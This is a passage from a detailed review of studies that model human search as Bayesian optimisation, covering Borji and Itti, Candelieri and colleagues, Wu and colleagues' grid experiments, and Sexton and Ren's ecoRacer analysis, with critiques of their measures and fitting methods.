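Some of these measures are weak. The students made nearly 300 clicks on each curve. If those clicks were scattered at random, a point on the 600-unit axis would typically lie about one unit from the nearest click, so almost any algorithm would score well on point matching. The two agreement measures use only the most common location or step size from the students' distribution.

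### Screen height, stopping and differences between students

The published reviews of Borji and Itti give reasons to doubt that people outperformed the algorithms. One reviewer pointed out that students could tell from a result near the bottom of the screen that they were far from the maximum, and no algorithm had this information. Borji and Itti had tried to remove the clue by adding a random margin of up to half the curve's height above and below each curve. But according to the formula in their reply, the peak always fell in the top quarter of the plot, so students who had seen only lower points could tell that they had not found it. Borji and Itti conceded that this may have helped people a little, but noted that many of the algorithms had no way to use such information.

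Another reviewer objected that students were deciding when to stop as well as where to look. Bayesian optimisation had approached the peak as fast as the students, so a better stopping rule might have let it match them. Borji and Itti replied that the algorithms also stopped on their own, under many different settings. This is a reasonable answer for algorithms that stop once their steps become small, but the Bayesian-optimisation methods ran for a fixed number of tries, between 5 and 35, whereas a student who was lucky on the fourth click could stop there.

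The first reviewer also asked how well the clicks of half the students would predict those of the other half. Without that figure, a low score for an algorithm could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the students differ from one another. Borji and Itti had argued that the students were consistent, citing standard deviations of 3.8 for the number of tries and 0.74 for the hit rate. The 0.74 must be a mistake, because a rate between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

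The same reviewer suggested replacing the four measures with one that gives the algorithm a person's first K results and compares the point it chooses next with the person's next click. Borji and Itti replied that genetic algorithms and DIRECT can't continue from someone else's clicks. A GP can, and they used one this way in their last experiment.

### Predicting, gathering information and searching

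The other six experiments separate what people expect from how they search. In the interpolation task, 20 students saw four points on a polynomial curve and guessed its height at the centre. In the extrapolation task, 16 others saw three points, the last at 100, and guessed the height at 200. Borji and Itti compared these guesses with the predictions of a GP fitted to practice curves of the same kind.

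The students and the GP both guessed quadratic and cubic curves well, so the true curve described the students' answers about as well as the GP did. Fifth-degree curves are more informative because the students got them wrong. Their interpolations were closer to the GP's predictions than to the true curve, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.053). A straight line through two neighbouring points predicted the students' interpolations as well as the GP did for cubic and fifth-degree curves, but it failed for quadratics and in every extrapolation task. The students had just practised on ten curves from the same family and seen each one in full, which may explain why their extrapolations didn't show the preference for straight lines found in function learning.

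In two further tasks, the same students first chose one extra point to look at, knowing they would then have to make a prediction. They tended to pick places where the GP's uncertainty was higher than at random locations. The GP's standard deviation at their choices was 82 per cent of the maximum for interpolation and 75 per cent for extrapolation. However, people could choose this way without using a GP. With a smooth kernel, uncertainty is highest in the widest gaps between known points, so a person who clicked somewhere in the biggest gap would produce much the same result.

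The sixth experiment was again about search. Twenty-one students saw four points on a curve and had two clicks to find its maximum. Their first clicks fell near the highest predicted mean, and their second clicks fell nearer still. Borji and Itti had expected the first click to go to an uncertain place and the second to the highest predicted mean.

A reviewer questioned why anyone should use the first of two clicks on the most uncertain point. Borji and Itti answered that students were paid according to their best result, so the best strategy was to choose the highest mean both times. This doesn't quite follow, because if only the better result counts, the last click should maximise EI, which still gives some weight to uncertainty. The highest mean is the right choice for the last click only if that click's own result is what counts.

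In the seventh experiment, 19 students searched curves drawn from a GP and could again stop when they liked. They took about nine clicks and found the peak 76 per cent of the time. After each click, Borji and Itti updated a GP with that student's results and recorded its predicted mean and uncertainty at the place the student clicked next. Students favoured places where the GP was uncertain for about the first six clicks, then relied more on the predicted mean.

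The figure of six clicks is less precise than it looks. Borji and Itti report that by about 6.4 clicks students had reached 58 per cent of the maximum and reduced the variance by 42 per cent. Those percentages add up to 100, which suggests that the boundary is where the rescaled curves for mean and uncertainty cross, so a different scaling would move it. Uncertainty also tends to fall as results accumulate, whatever the searcher intends.

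One reviewer asked Borji and Itti whether they could separate the GP's contribution from the acquisition function's. They replied that both mattered but gave most of the credit to the GP, because its settings were the same for every acquisition function and because the seventh experiment used no acquisition function. But a shared GP can't explain why the maximum-variance rule matched the students' step sizes so much worse than the other rules, and the seventh experiment didn't compare the GP with another surrogate. Separating the two contributions would require changing the surrogate while keeping the acquisition function fixed, and vice versa.

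### Matching single clicks within a threshold

Candelieri and colleagues varied both the surrogate and the acquisition function in their 2020 study. Players clicked on a blank two-dimensional panel, and each click left a dot whose size and colour showed the score. The surrogates were GPs with five different kernels and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and uses the spread among them as its uncertainty. Each surrogate was combined with EI, PI and UCB, with UCB's β set to 0, 0.5 or 1.

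The preprint by Candelieri and colleagues describes 15 functions and three versions of the game. The journal version adds that the analysis covers only the largest set of games that shared the same function and version, played by 60 people. In that version, players sought the highest score without knowing what it was. The function, Styblinski–Tang, has four peaks, one higher than the rest.

The method is close to the one that Borji and Itti's reviewer had proposed. After each click, the researchers fitted the surrogate to the player's results so far and calculated the next point under each acquisition function. They matched the player's next click to the acquisition function whose point was closest, or to none if that distance exceeded a threshold of 0.10 or 0.15. They then labelled each player with the acquisition function that had matched the most clicks.

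Fewer than 10 per cent of players matched none of the models. With β = 1, EI was usually the most common label, and in the best case (one of the rougher kernels, with a threshold of 0.15) it applied to 43 of the 60 players. With β = 0, which is pure exploitation, UCB was the most common. The researchers concluded that "greed is good" as a description of human search.

With GP surrogates, UCB with β = 0 was not significantly ahead of EI under any of the five kernels (the smallest p-value was 0.054), so the evidence favouring it over EI is weak. It was significantly ahead with the random forest. Each algorithm's share also depends on which others are compared, because each click counts for only one of them. Replacing an exploratory version of UCB with a greedy one can therefore reduce the number of players matched to EI, even if EI's choices are as close to the players' choices as before.

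Candelieri and colleagues also write that EI and UCB with β = 0 should in theory choose the same point. This is true of the EI formula they print, which leaves out uncertainty, but not of the standard one. In the four-position example, UCB with β = 0 would repeat position 0 after the first result, while EI would move to position 1. They add that EI can be almost flat over much of the panel, so the software may fail to find its maximum. Some of the points attributed to EI may therefore result from the numerical search rather than from EI itself.

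### How often random clicks would match

A click can match a model by luck, and the chance of this grows with the threshold and the number of models. If each side of the panel has length 1, a threshold of 0.15 gives a circle around the model's choice that covers 7 per cent of the panel. When the choices of several models are far apart, the areas of their circles add up. The table gives the largest share of random clicks that could match at least one model.

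| Threshold | One choice | Three choices | Fifteen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.15 | 7% | 21% | 100% |

Three acquisition functions with one surrogate give three choices, and the same functions with all five GP kernels give 15. Real coverage would be lower, because different kernels often lead to similar choices. Coverage also depends on the scale, and Candelieri and colleagues give the thresholds without units. If they measured distance in the function's usual coordinates, from −5 to 5, a threshold of 0.15 around one choice would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the panel, and a match would be impressive.

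The rule for labelling players matters even more. With three separate choices and a threshold of 0.15, a random player would match about 3.6 of 17 clicks. The published rule is ambiguous about whether "no match" can win the label. If it can, this player would almost always be labelled as matching nothing. If the label goes to the most frequent acquisition function regardless of how many clicks matched nothing, a single match is enough, and about 98 per cent of random players would be labelled with an acquisition function. Even under the stricter reading, a player could be labelled EI after matching EI on 6 of 20 clicks, PI on 5, UCB on 4 and nothing on 5.

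Random clicking is also an easy standard to beat. A harder one would be clicking near the best dot so far, which will often match a greedy model. Likelihood-based fitting makes such comparisons easier because every model must spread its probability over all the options.

Candelieri and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with five other methods, but only on the best location found by the end of the game. They used the version of Bayesian optimisation that had already matched the most players, which gave it an advantage. Its best locations were closer to the players' than those of DIRECT and random search. The differences from genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and particle swarms were not significant, with p-values of 0.062 to 0.073. Closeness at the end of the game also shows little about how the players searched.

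### Choices that no exploration weight explains

The group soon acknowledged this limit in *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans* (Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti, 2021), which warns that a model can match people's behaviour over a whole search without capturing how they balance exploration and exploitation at each step. They recruited 14 friends and relatives, gave them 20 clicks on each of ten functions, and tested whether any trade-off between predicted improvement and uncertainty could have led to each click after the third.

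A choice passes this test if no other option is at least as good on both counts and better on one. These choices form the Pareto frontier. *Mastering the exploration-exploitation trade-off in Bayesian Optimization* (Candelieri, 2023) explains that UCB can choose only from this frontier, whatever the value of β, while people also make choices off it.

In the four-position example, a result of 1 at position 0 leaves all four positions on the frontier, because the predicted mean falls and the uncertainty rises with every step away. Any choice therefore passes the test. If the searcher then tries position 1 and gets only 0.2, position 2 has a predicted mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.74, while position 3 has −0.07 and 0.99. Position 3 is higher on both, so no value of β would make position 2 the top choice, and choosing it would fail the test.

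The researchers call choices off the frontier "exasperated exploration" and liken them to random search. The name may be misleading, because in the example a searcher who picks position 2 is exploring less than one who picks position 3. A choice that fails the test doesn't fit the model's trade-off, but that doesn't mean the person explored too much.

The test also keeps some of the earlier flexibility, because the researchers used five kernels and counted the smallest of the five distances from the frontier. They also tried three measures of uncertainty, and more choices fell on the frontier when they used distance from earlier clicks than when they used the GP's standard deviation. People may well judge uncertainty by distance, but in the researchers' own illustration, more exploratory places also counted as Pareto choices under the distance measure. A fair comparison would therefore have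 to check how many random clicks would count as Pareto choices under each measure.

The cut-off for being "on" the frontier changed too. The first paper required a distance below 0.0001, while *Gamifying optimization* (Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti, 2021) used 0.5 for the same 14 players. It also measured how far each set of results was from perfect compliance. Under the distance-based measure of uncertainty, this ranged from 0 to 7.25 across the ten functions and from 2.67 to 5.80 across the 14 players, so compliance varied more by function than by player.

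Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2022), in *Explaining Exploration–Exploitation in Humans*, repeated the study with 39 people and returned to the stricter cut-off. The share of choices on the frontier ranged from 9 to 95 per cent, depending on the function. It was about 15 per cent for Styblinski–Tang, the only function in the 2020 analysis. The two studies measured different things, since a click can be close to a model's choice on the panel and still miss the frontier. Even so, it is hard to conclude from the earlier result that over 90 per cent of players chose as Bayesian optimisation would.

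The percentages depend on how the distances are scaled. When the researchers rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, the percentages for most functions changed by less than 4 percentage points, but the figure for the Beale function rose from 10 to 31 per cent.

The group attributes choices off the Pareto frontier to stress. Players who see little chance of improving, with few clicks left, start clicking almost at random. The group used the average score so far as an indirect measure, with lower scores indicating more stress. In the first 2021 study, average scores were significantly higher before Pareto choices on four functions, as the stress hypothesis predicts, and significantly lower on one. With 39 players, the split was four to three. The results for Styblinski–Tang went against the hypothesis both times.

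In the 2022 study the researchers also built an artificial searcher from these data. A decision tree used the average score and the number of clicks so far to predict whether a person's next choice would be on the frontier. It was right 73 per cent of the time on choices held out from its training, but always guessing "off the frontier" would have been right more than 60 per cent of the time. When the tree predicted a choice on the frontier, the searcher took one step of Bayesian optimisation. Otherwise, it clicked at random. The searcher beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on five of the ten functions, lost on three and did about equally well on two. Its wins show that occasional random clicks can help an optimiser on some functions, which could be true even if people's unexplained clicks were not random.

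## Fitting the model choice by choice

Fitting by likelihood scores a model by the probability it assigned to each option a person chose. This method doesn't need the distance thresholds used in the click-matching studies.

*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) had already shown that an algorithm related to UCB, with suitable parameters, could reproduce people's performance in a spatial search task. Wu and colleagues set the harder test of predicting each click. They ran three experiments, with 81, 80 and 80 people, and compared 27 models.

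### Searching for points on a hidden grid

Participants saw a set of blank tiles, each worth a hidden number of points, and had far fewer clicks than tiles. The first experiment had 30 tiles in a single row, and the other two had 121 tiles in an 11 × 11 grid. Each click showed the tile's reward plus a little random noise. Participants could click a new tile, or click an old one again and get roughly the same reward as before.

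In the second experiment in *Mapping the unknown* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2017), each person searched eight grids, and every round began with one random tile already open. Rounds alternated between a short horizon of 20 clicks and a long one of 40, so even a long round covered at most a third of the grid. The first experiment had 16 rounds, with horizons of 5 and 10 clicks.

A GP with the smooth kernel generated the rewards, so nearby tiles had similar values. Half the environments were rough (ℓ = 1) and half were smooth (ℓ = 2), and each participant searched only one type. Before starting, participants saw four fully uncovered examples of their type. The highest reward varied at random between 65 and 85 from grid to grid, so nobody could recognise the best tile from its value alone.

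The researchers also varied the goal. In the accumulation condition, people had to collect as many points as possible, with a bonus based on their average reward per click. In the maximisation condition, they had to find the largest reward, with a bonus based on their best click. In the second experiment, the maximisation bonus was proportional to the fourth power of the ratio between the best reward found and the highest available, so a tile worth 80 per cent of the maximum earned 41 per cent of the full bonus. Someone accumulating points should settle on a good tile fairly early, whereas someone looking for the maximum loses nothing by exploring until the last click.

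People in the second experiment did better on smooth grids than on rough ones. Longer rounds raised the best reward people found, but not the average reward in the accumulation condition. People seem to have kept exploring after finding tiles worth repeating.

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the generated grids with crop yields from 20 real fields, including wheat, barley, lemons and carrots. Each tile was a plot of land, with its yield rescaled to between 0 and 100. They used only fields whose median yield fell between 25 and 75 and whose neighbouring plots were at least slightly alike. They measured this similarity with Moran's I, which is close to 0 when there is no spatial pattern and approaches 1 when similar values cluster together. Moran's I was below 0.1 for 15 of the 20 fields, so a plot's yield was often a weak guide to its neighbours' yields.

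### From a person's history to a probability

Wu and colleagues combined maximum likelihood with cross-validation, in which a model has to predict rounds left out of the fitting. For the GP with UCB, the steps for each participant were as follows:

1. For every click in the training rounds, update the GP with the results seen so far in that round (with a noise variance of 1), score all the tiles, including open ones, and apply softmax.
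2. Find the values of ℓ, β and τ that maximise the likelihood of those clicks.
3. Keep the values fixed and predict each click in the left-out round.
4. Repeat with a different round left out each time.

They did this separately for short and long rounds. The second and third experiments had four rounds of each length, so each set of three parameters was fitted to three rounds, with a total of 60 clicks for short rounds or 120 for long ones.

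Leaving out a round protects against overfitting. A flexible model can fit noise in the training rounds, but this won't help it predict the round left out. Researchers can therefore compare models with different numbers of parameters without a separate penalty for complexity.

### What a pseudo-R² of 0.3 means

The log loss of a model is the sum of −ln p over all the left-out clicks, where p is the probability it gave to the tile the person clicked. Wu and colleagues compare this with the loss of a model that gives every tile the same probability:

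R² = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss of random choice)

This pseudo-R² is 1 for a model that gives every click a probability of 1, 0 for a model that performs at chance, and negative for a model that performs worse than chance. It does not measure the share of clicks the model predicts correctly or the share of variance it explains.

With 121 tiles, random choice gives each tile a probability of 0.8 per cent, so its loss per click is ln 121, or about 4.80. A model with a pseudo-R² of 0.3 has 70 per cent of that loss, or 3.36, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−3.36), about 3.5 per cent. The model therefore gives a typical click about four times the probability that chance would, but it still assigns about 96.5 per cent to the other 120 tiles combined.

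The 3.5 per cent is a geometric mean, so very different sets of predictions can produce it. A model would get the same score if it gave half the clicks a probability of 50 per cent and the other half 0.24 per cent. Such uneven predictions can easily occur in a task like this one, because a return to a known good tile may be much easier to predict than which new tile a person will try next.

The meaning of the score also depends on the number of options. With 30 tiles, a pseudo-R² of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 9.2 per cent, which is less than three times chance. Scores from the first experiment are therefore not directly comparable with those from the other two.

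### The rival models

Twenty-four of the 27 models combine a way of learning with an acquisition function. Half of these learn with a GP. The other half use the Bayesian mean tracker, which learns about each tile separately. It starts with the same mean m and variance v for every tile and, after a result y, changes only the tile that produced it:

m ← m + G(y − m)

v ← v(1 − G)

G = v / (v + θ²)

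Here θ² is the error variance, which Wu and colleagues estimated from each person's choices. Suppose m is 50, and v and θ² are both 500. Then G is one half, so a result of 80 raises the tile's mean to 65 and halves its variance. The neighbouring tiles stay at 50. This model can predict that a person will return to a good tile, but not which unopened tile they will choose.

Wu and colleagues used six acquisition functions. Besides UCB, EI and PI, they included pure exploitation, which uses only the predicted mean, and pure exploration, which uses only the standard deviation. The sixth chooses each tile with the probability that it is the best one on the grid. They estimated this probability by drawing 1,000 samples from the model's predictions and counting how often each tile was the best.

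The remaining models don't learn about rewards. In win-stay lose-sample, if the last click matched or beat the best result so far, the next click is equally likely to be the same tile or any tile directly beside it. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be any unopened tile. Local search gives more probability to tiles near the last click, whatever the reward was.

Every model except local search had a second version that favoured tiles near the last click. The table gives the pseudo-R² of the models that matter most for the comparison, with the second versions labelled "local".

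| Model | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP, UCB | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| GP, UCB, local | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GP, EI | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| GP, EI, local | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GP, pure exploitation, local | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Separate learning, UCB | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Separate learning, UCB, local | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Separate learning, pure exploration, local | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
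| Local search | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Win-stay lose-sample | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

### How well the best model did

In all three experiments, a GP with UCB best described more participants than any other model, although in the second and third it had to include the preference for nearby tiles. The parameters in the next table are medians across all participants, not just those the model described best.

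| Experiment | Best model | People best described | ℓ | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GP, UCB | 48 of 81 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | GP, UCB, local | 60 of 80 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 3 | GP, UCB, local | 47 of 80 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The exploration weight is close to 0.5 each time, so a typical searcher ranks tiles by about the 69th percentile of their predicted reward. Removing the uncertainty bonus from the best model in the second experiment, which leaves pure exploitation, makes its predictions much worse, lowering the pseudo-R² from 0.38 to 0.23.

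People seem to value unfamiliar tiles somewhat more while still considering the reward they expect. A GP model based only on uncertainty would choose the most unfamiliar tile, and without the preference for nearby tiles that model scored no more than 0.02 in any experiment. The fits therefore support a weaker claim than the one lead author Charley Wu makes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, where he says that people were "actively exploring the most unfamiliar options".

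The exploration weight β also varied with the goal in the first and third experiments. It was lower for people in the accumulation condition than for people in the maximisation condition, as it should be if β measures how much a person wants to explore. There was no difference in the second experiment. The model predicted accumulators better than maximisers in all three experiments, probably because accumulators returned more often to tiles they already knew.

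The generalising model's advantage over separate learning is less secure than the number of people it described best suggests. In the second experiment, the local versions of the two models with UCB scored 0.38 and 0.36. That difference multiplies the probability of a typical click by only about 1.1, although it compounds to a factor of roughly ten billion over a participant's 240 clicks. In the third experiment, both models had an average score of 0.33, and separate learning described 21 people best. The weak spatial patterns in the crop fields may explain this, since generalising helps little when neighbouring tiles have little in common.

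None of these scores shows how much better a model could do. Some of what people do is effectively random, so even the right model would score below 1. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) argues that such models can be used to estimate how predictable people are, even though they don't explain how anyone makes a choice.

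For the data of Wu and colleagues, Oh and Gobet list an average loss of 1.83 per choice for Centaur, 2.76 for a specialised cognitive model and 3.40 for chance. Since 3.40 is ln 30, these numbers appear to come from the experiment with 30 tiles. They correspond to a pseudo-R² of 0.46 for Centaur and 0.19 for the cognitive model. Wu and colleagues report a higher value of 0.29 for the cognitive model, at least partly because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. Centaur's score is still well above 0.29, which suggests that people's clicks contain a good deal of regularity that the GP and UCB miss. Some of this regularity may come from habits that carry over between rounds, which Centaur can pick up because it reads the whole session, while the GP starts afresh on each grid.

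### Staying near the last choice

The basic Bayesian-optimisation loop does not use the position of the last choice. It treats a set of results the same way in any order, and it has no penalty for moving across the grid. People did not search this way. In the second experiment, local search, which ignores rewards, predicted people's choices better (0.28) than the standard model, the GP with UCB (0.24).

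To add locality, Wu and colleagues divided each tile's score by its distance from the last click, counted in steps along rows and columns:

local score(x) = q(x) / distance(x, last click)

The last tile counts as one step away, so it has the same weight as its direct neighbours. A tile five steps away keeps a fifth of its score. If its UCB is 1.0 and a neighbouring tile has 0.3, the local scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the neighbour scores higher. The rule adds no parameter to estimate, so extra flexibility in the fitting doesn't explain the better predictions.

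This rule is sensitive to where zero falls on the reward scale, so the scale is worth checking first. Adding 10 points to every score has no effect on an ordinary softmax, but it changes the result when the scores are divided by distance. If some scores are negative, the division favours distant tiles, because dividing a negative score by a larger distance brings it closer to zero, and −0.1 is higher than −0.5. Setting the prior mean to zero is harmless in the basic model but can therefore cause problems here.

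Adding locality raised the GP and UCB model's score from 0.24 to 0.38 in the second experiment and from 0.14 to 0.33 in the third, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.23 in the first, which used a single row of tiles. It improved the separate learning model's score in every experiment, perhaps because staying near the last click is a crude substitute for generalisation. When a person stays in a good area, a model that uses only the location of their last click will predict many of the same clicks as one that generalises from the rewards found there.

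Much of the local models' predictive success has nothing to do with rewards. Separate learning with pure exploration doesn't use rewards, because a tile's variance depends only on how often the person has clicked it. With locality added, this model amounts to opening a new tile close to the last one. It scored 0.33 in the second experiment, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0 per cent for a typical click. The best model, which uses the rewards and generalises from them, reached 5.1 per cent.

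The difference is clearer in simulated searches. Wu and colleagues (2017) let several models search on their own, using parameters estimated from participants. Local search collected almost the same average reward as random clicking, and the best tiles it found were worse. The GP with UCB was close to people on both measures.

In long rounds, about half of the participants in the accumulation condition began to earn less around the middle of the round, close to the point where a short round would have ended. The simulated searchers in the later paper tended not to show this drop. The model has one β for all long rounds, so it can't represent a person who finds a good tile, uses it for a while and then decides to look around again.

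In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020) provide evidence against the simplest explanation for locality, that people avoid moving the mouse. Their 129 participants used arrow keys to move around an 8 × 8 grid, and each trial began at a random place. Returning to the area of the last choice therefore took effort, yet people still chose much closer to it than chance would predict. They also moved further away after low rewards than after high ones, which a fixed preference for nearby tiles doesn't explain.

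Locality also appears in later studies that used the same kind of model to compare age groups (*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*) or patients (*Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, Meder, Sterf and colleagues, 2026). In the Parkinson's study, for example, the most common choice in every group was a tile right beside the last one.

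### Generalising less than the rewards allow

The fitted length-scales were shorter than those of the functions that generated the rewards. In the second experiment the median ℓ was 0.76, while the true values were 1 for rough grids and 2 for smooth ones. With ℓ = 0.76, the correlation between rewards is 0.42 for neighbouring tiles and only 0.03 for tiles two steps apart. On the smooth grids the true correlations were 0.88 and 0.61. Someone with the median ℓ would therefore learn almost nothing from a tile two steps away, even though such a tile was quite informative on the smooth grids.

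Wu and colleagues call this undergeneralisation. Their 2020 study found it again with true length-scales of 2 and 4. It also appeared when the options were striped patterns that differed in tilt and number of stripes, so it isn't limited to positions on a grid.

There are two reasons to be careful about reading ℓ as a belief about the environment. First, people on smooth grids had about the same fitted ℓ as people on rough ones, although everyone had seen four uncovered examples of what to expect. Second, the estimate depends on the rest of the model. Adding locality raised the median ℓ from 0.54 to 0.76 in the second experiment and from 0.50 to 0.96 in the first, where the true value for rough environments was 1. Part of the apparent undergeneralisation may therefore be a preference for nearby tiles, which can be captured in the basic model only by a short length-scale. Even so, the fitted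 ℓ for people on smooth grids stayed well below 2 with or without locality.

Recovery tests on simulated data suggest that the procedure ranks people's length-scales fairly reliably, but the estimates could still all be somewhat too short.

Wu and colleagues used simulations to test how generalising too little affects search performance. They generated environments with one length-scale and had a GP and UCB searcher explore them using another. Both length-scales ranged from 0.1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, giving 900 combinations, and they ran 100 searches for each. The searcher's β and τ were close to the participants' medians.

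Searchers with an ℓ below the true value could do better than searchers with the correct one. In the row of tiles this happened mainly in the first five clicks, and on the grid it happened early in the round. The effect of ℓ can disappear later, because a searcher who has tried most of the options no longer has to guess their values.

A short length-scale might help because it stops one low reward from putting the searcher off nearby tiles. Suppose that the prior mean is 50 and the first tile yields 20. Ignoring noise, a searcher with ℓ = 2 lowers the predicted reward of a tile two steps away to about 32, while one with ℓ = 0.76 leaves it at about 49. If that tile happens to be good, the second searcher is more likely to try it. Narrow generalisation is a disadvantage after a high reward, because it raises expectations only for the tiles right beside it. But this matters less if the searcher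 can climb towards a peak one tile at a time.

The simulations show that a short ℓ can work well with the other fitted parameters, so people may lose little by undergeneralising. They don't show that undergeneralising is the best strategy. The simulated searchers used values of β and τ fitted to people who already generalised narrowly, and a searcher with the correct ℓ might do better with a different β. The simulated searchers also had no preference for nearby tiles, although the best model of people on the grid included one.

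The crop fields have no true ℓ to compare with the estimates, so Wu and colleagues asked which values would have worked best there. They simulated searches with ℓ from 0.1 to 3, using 10,000 samples from the 20 fields. Performance usually peaked within the middle half of participants' estimates. Larger values of ℓ mostly made no difference or reduced performance, except for the average reward after 40 clicks. They add that narrow generalisation could also save effort, because a searcher who expects distant tiles to be unrelated can ignore most past results when judging a new one.

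## Recovering a strategy from a long design session

In the grid experiments, people chose among at most 121 tiles and made more than a hundred clicks each, and three parameters were enough to describe their search. An engineer working on a real design may have dozens of continuous variables and time for only a few dozen tries. Sexton and Ren made the main attempt to fit the Bayesian-optimisation loop to a search of this kind, using the records of ecoRacer players. Few players kept going for long, so Sexton and Ren wanted an algorithm that could learn a good player's way of searching and continue after the player quit.

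### The game and its players

Players of ecoRacer have 36 seconds to get their electric car to the end of the track, as Ren, Bayrak and Papalambros explain in *EcoRacer* (2015). They can set the final drive ratio between 10 and 40. A higher ratio gives the wheels more torque but lowers the top speed. The score is the share of the battery charge left at the finish.

The researchers announced the game to an engineering class at the University of Michigan and on social media. Only 51 of the 124 players played more than ten times. To find out how good a run could be, they used dynamic programming, which searches through combinations of position and speed for the way to reach the finish using the least charge. This requires a full model of the car and the track, which players don't have. The resulting run kept 43.8 per cent of the charge with a drive ratio of 18. The best player kept 43.2 per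 cent with the same ratio.

Ren and colleagues also ran a standard Bayesian-optimisation algorithm with expected improvement (EI). It beat most players in the long run, largely because those players gave up early, but the best players were ahead of it in the first plays.

The players had more information than the algorithm. A bar showed the battery charge during each run, and afterwards players could look at graphs of their speed and motor efficiency. They also saw the leading scores and the drive ratios that produced them, so a player could copy a good ratio without learning anything from their own results. The surrogate model that Sexton and Ren later fitted to the players uses only the final scores from each player's own runs.

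### From 18,160 steps to 31 numbers

For each run, the game records the acceleration and braking signal at 18,160 steps along the track. A few dozen runs are too few to estimate how a player generalises across that many variables, so the researchers needed a shorter description of each run.

Ren and colleagues had written a control formula by hand. It combined slope, speed, distance to the finish and time left, using nine weights. The car accelerated when the total reached 1 and braked when it fell to −1. Sexton and Ren objected that the formula assumes players track all these quantities, which nobody had tested.

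Sexton and Ren used independent component analysis instead. This method finds patterns that are as statistically independent as possible and can be added together in different amounts to reproduce the recorded signals. The patterns peak at different places on the track, so the amount of each one roughly indicates how a player drove along one stretch. Thirty of these amounts and the drive ratio make up the 31 numbers that describe a run. Sexton and Ren rescaled each number to lie between −1 and 1.

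This description assumes that players divide the track into stretches and decide what to do in each, but some players may have thought differently. If a player decides to stop accelerating above a certain speed, that one decision changes many stretches at once, and in the model this counts as a large jump to an unfamiliar design.

Sexton and Ren chose 30 patterns as a compromise, mainly to suit Bayesian optimisation. Thirty patterns explain over 95 per cent of the variance in the control signals, and 31 variables are few enough for the optimisation to work. Three statistical criteria for choosing the number of patterns gave 187, 373 and 464. Sexton and Ren point out that 187 decisions in 36 seconds would be one every 192 milliseconds, which is close to a known limit on human attention, so a person could conceivably make that many.

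A description that captures most of the variance in the controls can still lose details that affect the score, such as exactly when a player starts to brake. Ren and colleagues had this problem with their nine weights. When they replayed the converted runs, the scores differed from the original ones.

### Working back from the runs to the kernel

Sexton and Ren's kernel has a separate weight λᵢ for each of the 31 variables:

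k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Each weight corresponds to a length-scale through λᵢ = 1/(2ℓᵢ²), so a large weight means narrow generalisation along that variable. Sexton and Ren write Λ for the whole set of weights, and Λ = 0.01 means that every weight is 0.01.

The method assumes that a session has two phases. In the first K₀ runs, the player explores by trying designs far from all earlier ones. The probability of a design in this phase is proportional to exp(a × d), where d is its distance from the nearest earlier design and a measures how strictly the player follows the rule. In the second phase, the player follows the Bayesian-optimisation loop, and the probability density of choosing design x is

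p(x) = exp(α EI(x)) / Z

Z = ∫ exp(α EI(x)) dx

Here α is 1/τ, and the integral Z covers the whole design space. If D is the volume of that space, the cost of a choice is

−ln(D p(x)) = ln(Z/D) − α EI(x)

Since Z/D is the average of exp(α EI) over all designs, the cost is zero when a choice is as likely under the model as under random choice, negative when it is more likely, and positive when it is less likely. In the four-position example, D is 4. Using EI with α = 10, position 1 has a probability of 0.44 and a cost of −0.57, while repeating position 0 has a cost of 1.02.

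The parameters with the lowest total cost over a session also maximise the likelihood. To find K₀, Sexton and Ren calculate the cost of every run under both phases, then try each possible switching point from the second run onwards.

The difficult part is Z. A grid with only two values per variable would already have more than two billion points in 31 dimensions, so Sexton and Ren estimate the integral from random samples. EI is often almost flat with a few narrow peaks, and evenly spread samples tend to miss the peaks. They therefore use importance sampling, which takes extra samples where the function may be high and then corrects for having done so. Half the samples come from the whole space, and half come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, centred on the design that the player actually chose. With n samples of each kind, the estimate is

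Z ≈ (1/n) Σ D exp(α EI(x)) / (1 + D q(x))

where q is the density of the normal distribution and the sum runs over both sets of samples. The denominator prevents the area around the player's choice from counting twice. In the main text, Sexton and Ren's formula has EI where exp(α EI) should be, but the appendix has the exponential, and anyone reusing the method will need it.

The extra samples help only with a peak at the player's own choice. If the other samples miss peaks elsewhere, Z comes out too small and the player's choice looks more probable than it should. The size of this error may vary with the weights, which could bias the estimates.

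### Tests on simulated searches

Sexton and Ren tested the method on searches whose parameters they knew. The black-box function was the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem, with 30 variables between −2 and 2. Each simulated search began with ten spread-out designs and then followed EI. They ran 30 searches for each of four values of Λ and checked which of those four values the method chose.

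In this space, the squared difference between two random values of one variable averages 8/3, so the squared distance between two random designs averages 80. The table shows the correlation between the results of two designs at that distance.

| Λ | ℓ | Correlation | True value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.71 | Effectively 0 | Yes |
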